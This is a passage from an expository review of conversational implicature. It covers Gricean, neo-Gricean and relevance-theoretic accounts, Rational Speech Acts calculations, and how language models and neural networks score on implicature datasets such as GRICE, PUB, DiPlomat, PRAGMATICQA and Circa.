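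Now suppose Ana asks where the keys are, and Ben says, "In the kitchen or the bedroom." The reasoning starts the same way but ends differently:

1. Ben said that the keys are in one of two rooms.
2. Ana wants to know which one. "In the kitchen" and "In the bedroom" are both shorter and more informative than what he said.
3. If he had believed either of them, he should have said it. So he does not believe that the keys are in the kitchen, and he does not believe that they are in the bedroom.
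4. Ana cannot go on to conclude that he thinks they are not in the kitchen. He would then have to believe that they are in the bedroom, which step 3 has ruled out.
5. He therefore does not know which room they are in.

So the competence assumption fits "some" but would lead to a contradiction with "or". The three answers draw on different knowledge:

| Ben's answer | What it implies | About the words | About the situation | About Ben |
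|---|---|---|---|---|
| He was at the office all day | No | "He" is Leo | What Ana asked, and where the keys were | He is trying to answer |
| Some of the cards are still in it | Not all of them are | "All" was available and stronger | Ana cares whether any are missing | He has looked |
| In the kitchen or the bedroom | He doesn't know which | Naming one room was available and stronger | Ana needs one place | He would say if he knew |

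### Where the theories part ways

Theorists disagree about what fills the gap in Grice's pattern between "he is cooperating" and one particular conclusion.

The neo-Griceans keep Grice's approach but use fewer principles. Laurence Horn replaced the maxims of quantity, relation and manner with two opposing principles. The Q-principle is to say as much as you can, so a listener can infer that a stronger statement is false. "He entered a house" normally suggests that the house was not his own. The R-principle is to say no more than you must, so a listener can fill in what is typical. "He broke a finger" suggests that the finger was his own. Levinson has three principles, which Allott also gives as rules of thumb for listeners. They are "What isn't said, isn't", that a simple description means a typical case, and that unusual wording means an unusual case. The third explains why "She got the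 machine to stop" suggests that she did not just press the off switch.

These principles explain the "some" example very well, since Ben didn't say "all", but they explain less about the office example. Allott reports the criticism that neo-Gricean theory concentrates on inferences triggered by particular words and fails to explain those that depend on a particular situation. Another criticism is that speakers don't usually make the strongest statement they can, only one strong enough for the purpose. If Ana had asked whether there was anything in the wallet to pay with, "Some of the cards are still in it" would answer her fully, and she would have less reason to think that any were missing.

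In relevance theory, the listener interprets all three answers by the same procedure. Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, define an utterance as more relevant the more worthwhile conclusions the listener can draw from it and the less effort this takes. By speaking, a speaker encourages the listener to expect that the utterance is worth the effort and is the most relevant one the speaker is able and willing to produce. The listener tries interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that meets these expectations.

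In their main example, Peter asks Mary whether John paid back the money he owed her, and she says, "No. He forgot to go to the bank." Peter now expects to hear why John didn't pay, and he readily thinks that someone who forgets to go to the bank may have no money to hand over. This explains John's failure only if "he" is John and the bank is a financial one rather than a riverbank, so Peter works out what both words mean along with the implied explanation. Ana's expectation of an answer about Leo could help her link "he" to Leo in the same way. On this view, her thinking does not follow the order of the numbered steps above.

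Grice and relevance theory also differ over speakers who hold something back. Suppose Ben has hidden the keys as a joke and says "In the kitchen or the bedroom" with a grin. Wilson and Sperber read Grice as holding that saying too little can implicate only that the speaker is unable to say more. A speaker who is unwilling to say more has stopped cooperating, and there is no implicature without the assumption of cooperation. Relevance theory allows listeners to conclude that the speaker is either unable or unwilling, because they expect only what the speaker is both able and willing to say. This seems to fit Ben's case, since Ana can tell from his grin that he knows where the keys are.

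The weakness of relevance theory is that nobody can measure mental effort or count worthwhile conclusions. Wilson and Sperber reply that relevance is comparative, and that people can often tell which of two remarks is more relevant without putting a number on either. This is plausible as psychology, but the theory still makes no prediction when the comparison isn't obvious.

### Whether the principles predict anything

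In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Implicature*, the philosopher Wayne Davis argues that none of these principles predicts particular implicatures. He points out that the reasoning used to derive "not all" would also produce denials that nobody infers. For example, "Several of the cards are still in it" is more informative than "Some of the cards are still in it", yet Ana does not conclude from the second that the first is false. Davis thinks the standard derivation looks convincing only because everyone already knows what conclusion it should reach.

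He finds the same arbitrariness in Grice's example, in which "Somewhere in the South of France" implies that the speaker doesn't know the town. If a less informative statement implies ignorance there, why does "some" imply "not all"? The competence assumption partly answers this, since the listener's view of what the speaker knows can determine which implication arises, but it doesn't help with "several".

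Horn's principles face a similar problem. If Q explains why we infer that the house was not his own, it should also lead us to infer that the finger was not his own. Levinson tried to settle such conflicts by ranking Q first, but Davis replies that this makes it harder to explain why we ordinarily take "He broke a finger" to mean his own finger.

Davis's alternative gives a large role to convention. English speakers customarily use "some" to convey "not all", and children learn the custom along with the language. Some of the best evidence for conventions comes from sentences that are trivially true. "War is war" suggests that war is terrible, while "A war's a war" suggests that one war is much like another. French speakers convey the first idea with a sentence that means "that is war". It is hard to see how anyone could work out these differences just by assuming that the speaker is cooperative.

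Jennifer Saul's review of Davis's 1998 book, *Wayne A. Davis, Implicature* (2001), accepts his examples but not his conclusion. Saul points out that Grice let listeners use background knowledge as well as his principles, and that this can include knowing what people customarily mean by a phrase. She also objects that Davis lets speakers implicate whatever they have in mind. In an example she adapts from him, Albert feels sick and Bettina says, "I'll go find an aspirin." Bettina believes that aspirin keeps aliens away, and she means that aliens are nearby and Albert should flee. Albert doesn't know about this belief. Saul sees little temptation to say that Bettina has implicated a warning, because Albert can make sense of her reply without assuming one.

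Saul concedes that vague implicatures are a serious problem for Grice. If someone writes only "Desmond uses lovely fonts" in a reference for a philosophy job, the reader might conclude that Desmond is a poor philosopher, that the department should not hire him, or that the writer thinks little of him. As with the friend who works in a bank, Grice would say that the writer implicates only that one of these is true. Saul doubts that any reader would have to work out such an open-ended claim, or that any writer would expect it. She also thinks cases like this are the norm.

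Other defenders weaken Grice's claim. Patrick Rysiew suggested that the speaker need only be likely to believe the implied thing, instead of having to believe it. Davis answers that a speaker can implicate something even when the evidence makes it no more likely than the alternatives. Michael Blome-Tillmann proposed using the derivation only to check whether something is an implicature, not to predict one. Davis points out that this check is not much use, because "not several" also passes it.

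Davis's objection is much stronger against the inference from "some" to "not all" than against the one from Ben's answer about the office. Convention may well explain why "all" is the alternative that matters, but no convention connects offices with keys. Davis recognises a general custom of answering a question by stating a related fact. Ana can rely on that custom to look for an answer in what Ben said, but she still needs to know where the keys were to work out what the answer is. The two kinds of item therefore test different things. A system could learn to infer "not all" from "some" as a habit attached to one word, but it would have to combine several facts to understand Ben's first reply.

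### Putting numbers on the inference

Rysiew's suggestion makes implicature a matter of probability. The Rational Speech Acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, calculates such probabilities. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes it as a listener reasoning about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a simpler listener.

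Let u be an utterance and w a possible state of the world. P(w) is the probability of w before anyone speaks. ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if u is true in w and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each set of results still has to be scaled to add up to 1.

The literal listener rules out the worlds in which the utterance is false:

L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) × ⟦u⟧(w)

The speaker prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the true world, minus a cost C(u) for long or awkward wording:

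S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(w | u) − C(u)])

The pragmatic listener asks how likely the speaker would have been to choose these words in each world:

L₁(w | u) ∝ P(w) × S₁(u | w)

The rationality parameter α controls how reliably the speaker picks the best utterance. The speaker chooses at random among true utterances when α is 0, and almost always chooses the best one when α is high. If costs are zero, the speaker's formula reduces to S₁(u | w) ∝ L₀(w | u)^α.

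We can model Ben's remark about the wallet with two worlds, one in which some but not all of the cards are there and one in which all of them are. Ben can say "some" or "all". The worlds are equally likely before he speaks, and neither utterance carries a penalty.

A literal listener who hears "some" gives each world a probability of 0.5, because "some" is true in both. On hearing "all", the literal listener is certain that all the cards are there. If only some are there, Ben can truthfully say only "some", so he says it with probability 1. If all are there and α is 1, "some" has a weight of 0.5 and "all" a weight of 1, so he says "some" with probability 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. Ana, as the pragmatic listener, compares the two cases:

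L₁(not all | "some") = 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75

With α at 4, the weight of "some" in the second world drops to 0.5⁴ = 1/16, and Ben says it with probability 1/17.

| | α = 1 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben says "some" when only some are there | 1 | 1 |
| Ben says "some" when all are there | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Ana's probability of "not all" after "some" | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The better Ana thinks Ben is at choosing his words, the more she can infer from his choice. She is never certain of the inference, so he can still add "in fact, all of them".

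Background knowledge enters through P(w). Suppose Ana was already 90% sure that all the cards were there, with α at 1 and everything else unchanged. Hearing "some" lowers that to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. She is less sure than before but still thinks that Ben is probably understating. Scontras and colleagues consider it an advantage that the model separates what an utterance suggests from what the listener ends up believing.

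In the basic model, the speaker knows the true world, so the model cannot produce "I don't know" as an implicature. In extended versions, the speaker can be uncertain, and he chooses the words that bring the listener's beliefs closest to his own. For "in the kitchen or the bedroom", Ben might know that the keys are in the kitchen, know that they are in the bedroom, or think both equally likely. He must use "or" if he is unsure, because he can't safely name either room, but if he knows, he uses it with probability 1/3 when α is 1. If the three states are equally likely beforehand, Ana's probability that he doesn't know, after hearing "or", is 1/(1 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 0.6 when α is 1 and 0.89 when α is 4.

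With equal priors, the speaker's formula amounts to multiplying truth, informativeness and economy, which Scontras and colleagues match to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner. The basic formula has no term for relevance. Some versions add the question the speaker is addressing, and modelling Ben's answer about the office would require one of those.

### Where the alternatives come from

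The result of 0.75 depends on which utterances Ben can choose from, which is an assumption of the model rather than a result of it. Ben could also have said "some but not all", which is true only in the first world. If this is added to his options with no penalty for using it and α is 1, he says plain "some" with probability 1/3 in both worlds. Ana then learns nothing from "some", and her probability of "not all" falls from 0.75 to 0.5. This illustrates Davis's objection that the implicature exists only if the right alternatives are on the list.

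One remedy is to penalize length. With a penalty of 2 on the longer phrase, the probability of "not all" recovers to 0.70. But someone still has to choose the penalty and list the utterances and worlds. For the office reply, the worlds would have to specify where the keys were, and the utterances would have to include everything Ben might sensibly have said. Researchers have usually written these lists by hand, which limits the model to small, prepared examples. A fixed dictionary of alternatives is hard to substitute for them, because what a listener expects a speaker to say changes with the context. These expectations also concern concepts more than exact words, as Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023) found in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*.

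Language models can write the lists instead. *On the Same Wavelength* (2025) tried this with a party game in which one player gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale between two opposites. For 75 on a scale from hot to cold, a clue might be "early winter". A language model acted as the literal listener and generated the alternative clues. The researchers then applied the speaker and listener formulas with α set to 1. The formulas improved accuracy significantly when models had to choose a clue, but not when they guessed the number. Without the formulas, the larger models already guessed about as well as people.

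*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, July 2026) applied the idea to several kinds of implicature. In its framework, a language model proposes and evaluates alternatives, and ordinary program code carries out the steps of a theory. One study tested inferences from unusual wording, so the language model had to suggest other ways to describe the same event. People rated its suggestions about as natural as suitable wordings that the researchers had written.

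Their broadest study follows Grice's maxims rather than the Rational Speech Acts formulas. In one item, someone asks Betsy how Alex's performance at a talent show went, and Betsy replies, "Alex sang a song." The language model first checks the reply against a list of maxims, and the program picks the violation that best fits the reply, such as giving too little information. The language model then proposes four things Betsy might have meant and matches each to one of four printed options. The option with the most matches becomes the program's answer. The intended answer for this item is that the performance was dull. When Betsy says instead that Danny's performance was excellent, the intended answer is that she doesn't want to talk about Alex's. Wilson and Sperber say Grice's theory cannot accommodate this kind of unwillingness.

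Tsvilodub and colleagues wrote 120 such items, had 285 people answer two each, and added 20 items from an earlier study. They ran the procedure repeatedly with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared it with asking the same model directly what the speaker meant. Across the three models, the procedure roughly doubled the odds of choosing the intended meaning. It also matched the distribution of people's answers across the intended, literal and irrelevant options much more closely.

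But the improvement came from the two weaker models. With GPT-4o, the step-by-step version fitted the human answers about as well as a single question did. GPT-4o was an old model by July 2026, so a newer one might gain even less.

Most of the benefit came from having the model propose interpretations before choosing one, rather than from the maxims. When the researchers removed the maxims and kept only the step that proposes interpretations, the odds of a correct choice were about 75% higher than with a single question. When they replaced the maxims with irrelevant statements, such as that the answer is relevant to building a house, the odds were about 68% higher. The real maxims did better than either variant.

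The individual steps show why. People rated the proposed interpretations about as natural as the researchers' intended ones. But GPT-3.5 judged the maxims poorly, marking almost all of them as violated whatever the reply, while people were more reluctant to mark violations. Tsvilodub and colleagues speculate that a listener may need only a good supply of likely meanings, without checking the maxims. That would be closer to relevance theory, in which the listener tries interpretations as they come to mind, although the study did not test that theory.

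## Tracking entities when the facts are implied in dialogue

A text about a house can state its facts one by one. Some of the apples are in a basket in the kitchen, and the rest are somewhere else. Bob did not put them in the kitchen. The oranges are on the patio or in the cellar, and Bob does not know which. A reader can copy each fact into a record like the one about Mary, John and their apple. Alice could learn much the same by talking to Bob:

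| Alice asks | Bob replies | What Alice learns |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the apples? | There's a basket in the kitchen. | The apples are in the kitchen. |
| Did you put them there? | I was in the living room. | Bob did not put the apples in the kitchen. |
| Are they all there? | Some are. | Some of the apples are not in the kitchen. |
| And the oranges? | On the patio or in the cellar. | Bob does not know where the oranges are. |

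The word "apples" appears only in Alice's first question, so a program that looked for a room in the same sentence as the apples would find nothing. To learn that some apples are not in the kitchen, Alice has to combine "apples" from that question, "kitchen" from Bob's reply to it, "all" from her third question and "some" from his reply to that. The conversation also doesn't follow the order of events, since "I was in the living room" describes a time before Alice asked anything.

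The oranges cause a different problem, since there is no single room to write down. When a text stated every fact, each sentence turned one state into another. In a conversation, the listener needs a set of states that could still be true:

Sₜ = f(Sₜ₋₁, qₜ, rₜ)

Here qₜ and rₜ are the question and the reply at step t, and Sₜ is the set of states that remain possible afterwards. Suppose Alice knows there are six apples. "Some are" leaves five possibilities for the number of apples in the kitchen (one to five), and Bob's last reply leaves two possible places for the oranges, so ten combinations remain. If Bob then adds, "Actually, all the apples are there", Alice has to restore a possibility she had ruled out, although nobody has moved an apple. She can do this cleanly only if she remembers which entries Bob stated and which she inferred.

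Alice and Bob also know different things. In the stories about Sally and Anne, the reader learns who was in the room and can work out what each character believes, but Alice has to infer what Bob knows from how he answers. A reader can use the conversation to answer "Does Bob know where the oranges are?" but not "Where are the oranges?"

### Generating the conversations

Zheng, Qiu and colleagues (2021) created *GRICE*, a large dataset of conversations like this one. It is named after Grice, and the name is short for a grammar-based dataset for recovering implicature and conversational reasoning.

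A program first sets up a small world, much as bAbI's simulation does. It places random numbers of objects in rooms and gives each person an earlier location. For each object, it chooses who put it there from the people who had been in that room. If someone is asked whether they put the apples in the kitchen, the reply "I was in the living room" therefore reliably means "no", because in this world only someone who was in the kitchen can have put apples there.

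A grammar then writes the conversation, one question and reply at a time. It is a tree of choices. At some points the program must include every branch, such as a question and an answer, and at others it picks one branch from several. A single turn might develop like this:

1. The program picks a topic from four: where a person was, what a person did, where an object is, or how many objects there are. Here it picks what a person did.
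2. It picks a yes-no question and a reply that avoids both "yes" and "no".
3. It picks sentence templates, such as "Did you put the [object] in the [room]?" and "I was in the [other room]."
4. It fills the gaps with "apples", "kitchen" and "living room".

The same choices produce the explicit meaning, "Bob didn't put the apples in the kitchen", so nobody has to label it by hand. Each turn also limits what can come next. To vary the wording, the program swaps "put" for "left", "dropped" or "placed", uses words like "them" and "there" for things already mentioned, and shortens some follow-up questions to the form "What about the pears?"

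The recipe has no step that moves objects while Alice and Bob talk. GRICE therefore tests whether a system can infer a fixed state from hints more than whether it can track changes.

### Five kinds of reply

About 27% of the replies in the training conversations answer the question explicitly. Zheng and colleagues sort the rest into five types of implicature:

| Type | Question | Reply | Explicit meaning | Share of training replies |
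|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Where did you see the apples? | There is a basket in the kitchen. | The apples are in the kitchen. | 9.9% |
| Strengthening | Are some of the apples in the kitchen? | All of them are there. | Every apple is in the kitchen, not only some. | 22.5% |
| Limiting | Are all the apples in the kitchen? | Some are. | Not all the apples are in the kitchen. | 6.3% |
| Ignorance | Where did you see Jack? | He was in the kitchen or the bedroom. | Bob is not sure where Jack was. | 23.5% |
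| Close-but | Did you put the apples in the kitchen? | I was in the living room. | Bob did not put the apples in the kitchen. | 10.5% |

Limiting replies carry a scalar implicature, in which "some" implicates "not all". Ignorance replies work like Ben's "in the kitchen or the bedroom", and close-but replies resemble his answer about the office.

In the strengthening example, "All of them are there" literally means that all the apples are in the kitchen. Bob could not take that back without contradicting himself, so it is not an implicature in the usual sense. A system needs to work out what "them" and "there" refer to, but it does not need to infer why Bob chose those words. Strengthening accounts for 31% of the training replies labeled as implicatures in GRICE, so a good overall score is weaker evidence of understanding implied meaning than the dataset's name suggests.

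### Choosing a meaning and answering a question

GRICE has two tasks. In the meaning task, a system reads the conversation up to a reply and chooses the reply's explicit meaning from four options. In one example, Alice asks where the oranges are, and Bob says that Jack saw some in the kitchen. She asks whether Jack put them there, and Bob replies, "He put them there and went to the bedroom." The right option is that Jack put the oranges in the kitchen and then went to the bedroom. The program has four ways to make wrong ones:

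| Wrong option | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Bob put the oranges in the kitchen and then went to the bedroom. | It links "he" to the wrong person. |
| Jack was in the bedroom. | It is true but is not what the reply conveys. |
| The oranges are in the bedroom. | It is a false statement about things in the conversation. |
| Jack went to the bedroom and then put the oranges in the kitchen. | It reverses the order, in a template that the researchers wrote to be nearly right. |

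Each item has three wrong options drawn at random from a pool, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The example about Jack shows why the pool is useful. A system has to resolve "he", "them" and "there" and infer from "and" that Jack went to the bedroom afterwards, an inference Grice would explain by his maxim that speakers should be orderly.

The questions in the question task are about the whole conversation and have one-word answers. In another conversation, Bob says that the oranges may be in the kitchen or the patio, and that Jack put the apples in the kitchen and went to the bedroom. The questions are where the apples are (kitchen), who moved them (Jack) and whether Bob knows where the oranges are (no). Only the question about what Bob knows depends on an implicature. The other two require a system to link "them" to the apples.

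Zheng and colleagues trained several networks on 6,000 conversations of ten turns each. They tested them on 5,000 shorter ones, with 1,000 for each type of implicature. Twenty people did each task on a sample of 100 conversations. These were the accuracies in 2021:

| Reader | Meaning task | Question task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recurrent network | 83.5% | 55.8% |
| Recurrent entity network | 91.2% | 53.2% |
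| Relation network | 95.3% | 65.5% |
| Memory network | 97.3% | 67.3% |
| BERT | | 71.1% |
| Memory network with inference module | | 73.1% |
| People | 98.5% | 97.5% |

The recurrent entity network had the lowest score on the question task, although its designers built it to track entities and their properties. The difference between training and test conversations does not explain the low scores. On a separate set of conversations with the same length and mix of replies as the training data, the memory network scored 64.7% on the question task, slightly below its test score.

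### Did the networks fail to use what they recovered?

People did almost equally well on both tasks, but the memory network scored 30 points lower on the question task. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that a network can pick out implied meanings without understanding the conversation well enough to use them.

Guessing alone cannot explain the difference between the two tasks. On the meaning task, the memory network's score was 98% of the way from chance to the human score. On the question task it was at most 69% of the way, a figure that assumes guessing would score zero.

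The format of the tasks matters more. In the meaning task, a network only has to pick the right sentence from four options, but in the question task it has to find the answer in its whole vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues also tried a harder version of the meaning task, in which they trained networks to write out the explicit meaning and then ranked the options by probability. The memory network's score dropped from 97.3% to 88.8%, and the standard recurrent network's from 83.5% to 65.0%. Some of the success on the meaning task therefore came from training with the options provided. The meaning task is also narrower, because it concerns one specified reply, whereas a question can be about any turn.

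A bigger problem is that the two scores seem to come from two networks with the same design, one trained to choose meanings and the other to answer questions. The second was never trained to recover explicit meanings, so we can't conclude from its errors that it recovered them and then failed to use them.

Zheng and colleagues addressed this more directly by training an inference module to produce the explicit meaning of each reply and combining its output with the memory network. Accuracy on the question task rose from 67.3% to 73.1%, and it improved by more than 25% for some types of implicature. This is reasonable evidence that access to the implied meaning helps. But the module also added training and made the network larger, and the study did not compare it with an equally large module trained on something else. The module closed only 5.8 of the 30.2 points between the network's original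 accuracy and human accuracy.

A cleaner test would give the network the correct explicit meanings. If it then answered nearly every question correctly, its main weakness would be inferring those meanings from the dialogue. If it still scored about 73%, the problem would be tracking facts even when they are stated explicitly.

### Language models on the same conversations

Later language models were tested on these conversations without thousands of training examples. *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) contains 14 tests of pragmatics, two of which come from GRICE. One uses 2,000 items from the meaning task. The other uses 2,000 yes-no questions that contain words such as "there" or "you", whose reference depends on the conversation. The models received either three worked examples or none.

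*Survey on Computational Approaches to Implicature* (Anuranjana, Mallepally and colleagues, 2024) lists accuracies on PUB's GRICE items, apparently from the meaning task. People scored 93.7%, Flan-T5-XXL 82.9% and GPT-3.5 78.1%. Llama 2 scored 75.9% with 70 billion parameters and 56.3% with 7 billion.

All of these models scored lower than the memory network from 2021, even though they could handle far more varied language. This is probably because the memory network was trained on thousands of conversations built from the same templates, so it could learn which meaning always went with each form of question and reply. The two studies used different items and conditions, so the exact size of the difference means little, but the difference is a good reason not to read 97.3% as a general ability to understand implied answers.

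Sravanthi and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the yes-no questions. The models did worse than people on these questions, which need almost no world knowledge, so the researchers infer that models lack pragmatic ability rather than knowledge. That does not follow, because a model could also fail by losing track of which room "there" referred to several turns earlier, which is a problem of reference.

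Human results on these questions were also lower than in 2021. People's answers had a correlation of 0.685 with the answer key, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If "yes" and "no" are about equally common, that is an accuracy of roughly 84%, compared with 97.5% on the original question task. PUB's three readers were fluent English speakers who had graduated from a technical university, so some of the questions were probably confusing or had doubtful answers in the key.

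Researchers still use these items. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) includes the yes-no questions among its tests of pragmatics. *AwarenessBench* (2026) takes 150 questions from across PUB, after discarding any that GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-72B all answered correctly. None of those three is among today's strongest models, so a current model's score on the remaining questions will understate how well it would do on PUB itself.

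The idea behind the inference module reappears in a different form in *Understand the Implication*, where Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to write a short explanation of an indirect answer before deciding whether it meant yes or no. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the average F1 score rose from 82.2 with training on labels alone to 93.3 with explanations. When the researchers replaced the correct explanations with wrong ones, some scores fell to about 2, so the content of the explanations mattered, not just the additional text.

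The same model also improved on a test of reference from PUB that was not part of its training. Its F1 was 15.8 before any of this training, 4.3 after training on labels alone, and 69.3 after training with explanations. A score of 4.3 is so low that the model was probably giving answers in the wrong form. Much of the improvement from 4.3 to 69.3 may come from fixing that, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that learning about implicature helps with reference.

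### What generated conversations leave out

Zheng and colleagues expected critics to call their dialogues unnatural, and they reply that the dialogues are unnatural in ways unrelated to implicature. They add that a typical snippet of real conversation contains at most one implicature, and that experts would have to label it, which introduces errors.

The point about implicature is hard to accept. Listeners infer what a speaker means by asking why he chose those words, but in GRICE a program chose them by picking a template. If someone asks where the apples are, "In the kitchen" is shorter and clearer than "There is a basket in the kitchen". A real speaker who mentioned the basket would probably have a reason, such as doubt about what was in it. GRICE's world also records where things are but not what Bob has seen. When Bob answers with "or", the correct answer is that he doesn't know, and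 a system can learn this link without a concept of uncertainty. Bob also never takes back an implicature, so a system doesn't need to distinguish what he said from what he implied.

Song-Chun Zhu and Zilong Zheng, two of the researchers behind GRICE, later agreed with part of this criticism. In *DiPlomat*, Li, Zhu and Zheng (2023) say that GRICE lacks diversity and has conspicuous patterns. Their own dataset has 4,177 dialogues from two decades of interviews on NPR, the American public radio network. In one, a former senator jokes that if he had stayed in office, the interviewer would have had him on so often that she would be sick of him. "Well, I doubt that, Senator," she answers. She is being polite, which a listener who heard only a comment on probability would miss.

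To find such moments, the researchers first used software to search the transcripts for idioms, exaggeration and similar features. Two crowdworkers then read each dialogue, marked every turn whose intended meaning differed from its literal meaning, and explained why. Other workers checked the explanations, and the researchers dropped 1,692 of the 5,869 dialogues that reached this stage.

The results partly support the defence of GRICE. DiPlomat's dialogues average 4.1 turns, of which 1.56 have an intended meaning that differs from the literal one, even though software had first searched for promising passages. A ten-turn training conversation in GRICE has about seven replies that count as implicatures. Labelling DiPlomat was also as difficult as Zheng and colleagues had feared. The workers often disagreed about which turns to mark and what they meant, and some gave opposite interpretations.

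### Questions about real interviews

DiPlomat's question-answering task has 19,482 questions. ChatGPT wrote them from the dialogues and the workers' explanations, with instructions to make them hard for anyone who had missed the intended meaning. Crowdworkers then answered each question in one word. Li and colleagues tested models with the dialogue alone and again with the workers' explanation added, which is the experiment missing from GRICE:

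| Model | Dialogue alone | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 20.2% | 29.6% |
| T5-small | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| UnifiedQA-large | 32.8% | 42.4% |
| ChatGPT | 40.6% | 45.1% |

ChatGPT's scores count as correct any reply that contains the expected word. When it had to reply with only that word, it scored 1.0% without the explanation and 1.5% with it, but these low scores reflect the scoring method more than ChatGPT's ability.

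The three smaller models, which had been trained on DiPlomat, gained 9 to 10 points from the explanations. Li and colleagues see this as proof that intended meanings matter, but an explanation can also contain the answer. In one example, a guest says that Congress may soon release the second half of a $700 billion bailout, now that Barack Obama has asked the sitting president to request the money. According to the explanation, Obama's request may speed things up. The questions are what may speed up the process and which president-elect asked for the money. The answers, "request" and "Obama", are both in the explanation, so a model could find them there without understanding what anyone had implied.

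Despite this help, UnifiedQA-large got more than half of the questions wrong. Some of the errors must come from requiring one-word answers. "Obama" would be a sensible answer to "What may speed up the process?", but the scoring would reject it. This task has no human baseline to show how many such cases there are. On a related task, where a model judges whether a turn carries a given meaning, Li and colleagues take human performance to be 100% because people wrote the meanings. That assumption is hard to reconcile with their own report that the workers contradicted one another.

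DiPlomat also lacks most of what makes GRICE relevant to entity tracking. Its tasks require recognising politeness, sarcasm and figures of speech, and sometimes require knowledge of American politics. They rarely require combining several replies to work out where something is or who put it there.

### Answers that say more than the question asked

In both datasets, the system interprets a conversation between other people. *PRAGMATICQA* (Qi, Du and colleagues, 2023) has the system answer the questions itself. If someone asks "Is there water on Mars?", "Yes" is correct but not very helpful. A better answer adds that the water is in ice caps near the poles, because the person would probably ask about that next. The question does not imply "and in what form?" in the way that Ben's answer about the office implies "no", so the answerer has to guess what the other person wants to know. Grice's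 maxim of quantity requires speakers to do this.

The dataset has 6,873 questions and answers from 881 conversations about films, games, books and other entertainment. At the start of each conversation, two crowdworkers said which topics they wanted to learn about or teach, and the software picked the topic that suited both best and assigned their roles. The student asks questions, and the teacher answers them using pages from Fandom, a collection of fan-written encyclopedias. The teacher first marks the text that answers the question literally, then marks other text that the student might want, and finally writes a natural reply that combines the two.

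When a student asked when the first Zelda game came out, the teacher gave the literal answer, 1986 in Japan and 1987 in the West, and added that the game's success led to sequels and that it influenced nearly all of them. On average, teachers gave 13.5 words of literal answer and 22.9 words of extra information.

Qi and colleagues score the extra text separately. Let L be the literal text in the key, A the extra text in the key, and Â the extra text that the system chose. The score is

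F1(Â − L, A − L)

where the minus sign means removing everything that is also in L. A system therefore earns nothing for repeating the literal answer as if it were additional information.

Their baseline system searched the Fandom pages and wrote an answer from the top five passages. On the test set, it scored 11.9 for literal text and 5.7 for extra text. Qi and colleagues conclude that it misses more than 90% of the useful information that people volunteer. However, the search found only 4.9% of the relevant passages, so the system usually had little chance of choosing the right text, whatever it inferred about the student. With 50 passages, the search found 14.8% of the relevant ones, but the score for extra text fell to 4.9.

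The score can also mislead in individual cases. In an answer about where Batman grew up, the system added that he had a happy and privileged life until he was about twenty. The correct age is eight, but the answer still scored 72.7 for extra text because most of the words matched. The score can also be too low. A different teacher might have mentioned the butler instead, and a system that did so would score nothing for a helpful answer. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that there are usually several good things to add and that a high score is not the only sign of a good answer.

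Their way of collecting conversations would still suit GRICE's subject. Researchers could show one person a simulated house, perhaps with some rooms hidden, and let another person ask where things are. The simulation would record the true state and what the first person could see, and the person answering would have a reason for their choice of words. People would probably answer directly most of the time, so such a dataset would need many more conversations than GRICE to contain the same number of implicatures.

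## How well models recover implied meanings and give them up

A wrong answer about a GRICE conversation can have several causes, because GRICE mixes implied meanings with pronouns, ellipsis and entity tracking. Most tests of implicature use short exchanges with clear references and ask only what the speaker meant. The simplest involve yes-no questions like Ana's about the keys. Such questions often get an indirect reply. Louis, Roth and Radlinski (2020), in *I'd rather just go to bed*, searched film dialogue for yes-no questions and found that only 53% of the replies were direct answers.

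### Yes or no

Louis and colleagues then built Circa, a dataset of 34,268 indirect answers in English. One group of crowdworkers wrote yes-no questions for ten everyday situations, such as meeting a new neighbour. A second group answered them without using "yes", "no" or similar words, and a third judged how the questioner would interpret each answer. Nobody told the second group what to mean, so some answers are not a clear yes or no. One person replied "It's supposed to rain" when asked about going fishing at the weekend, and all five judges took this as "probably no".

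The judges chose from eight labels, including "yes, subject to some conditions". All five agreed on 49% of the answers, and no label won a majority on 8%. When the researchers merged "probably yes" with "yes" and "probably no" with "no", full agreement rose to 71%.

BERT, trained on these labels, reached 85–88% accuracy in situations it had seen in training and 6 to 10 points less in new ones. But it reached 78–82% from the answer alone. Many answers in Circa, such as "I would love to", mean the same thing whatever the question was. But "Dinner would be lovely" accepts an invitation to dinner and turns down one to lunch. Circa has too few answers that depend on the question in this way for a high score to show much about how well a model interprets them.

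In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models can recover implied meanings without training on the task. They used 600 exchanges from an existing collection, such as the question "Did you leave fingerprints?" with the reply "I wore gloves". They made two versions of each exchange, one ending in "which means yes" and the other in "which means no", and a model passed if it gave the right version the higher probability. Probabilities were not available for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, so those models had to answer yes or no. Each score below is an average over six wordings of the prompt.

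| Reader | Further training | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| BlenderBot | On dialogue | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Flan-T5 | One instruction per dataset | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4 | An instruction for each example | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| Cohere, basic version | None | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Cohere, "command" version | An instruction for each example | 60.2% | 75.4% |
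| People | | 86.2% | |

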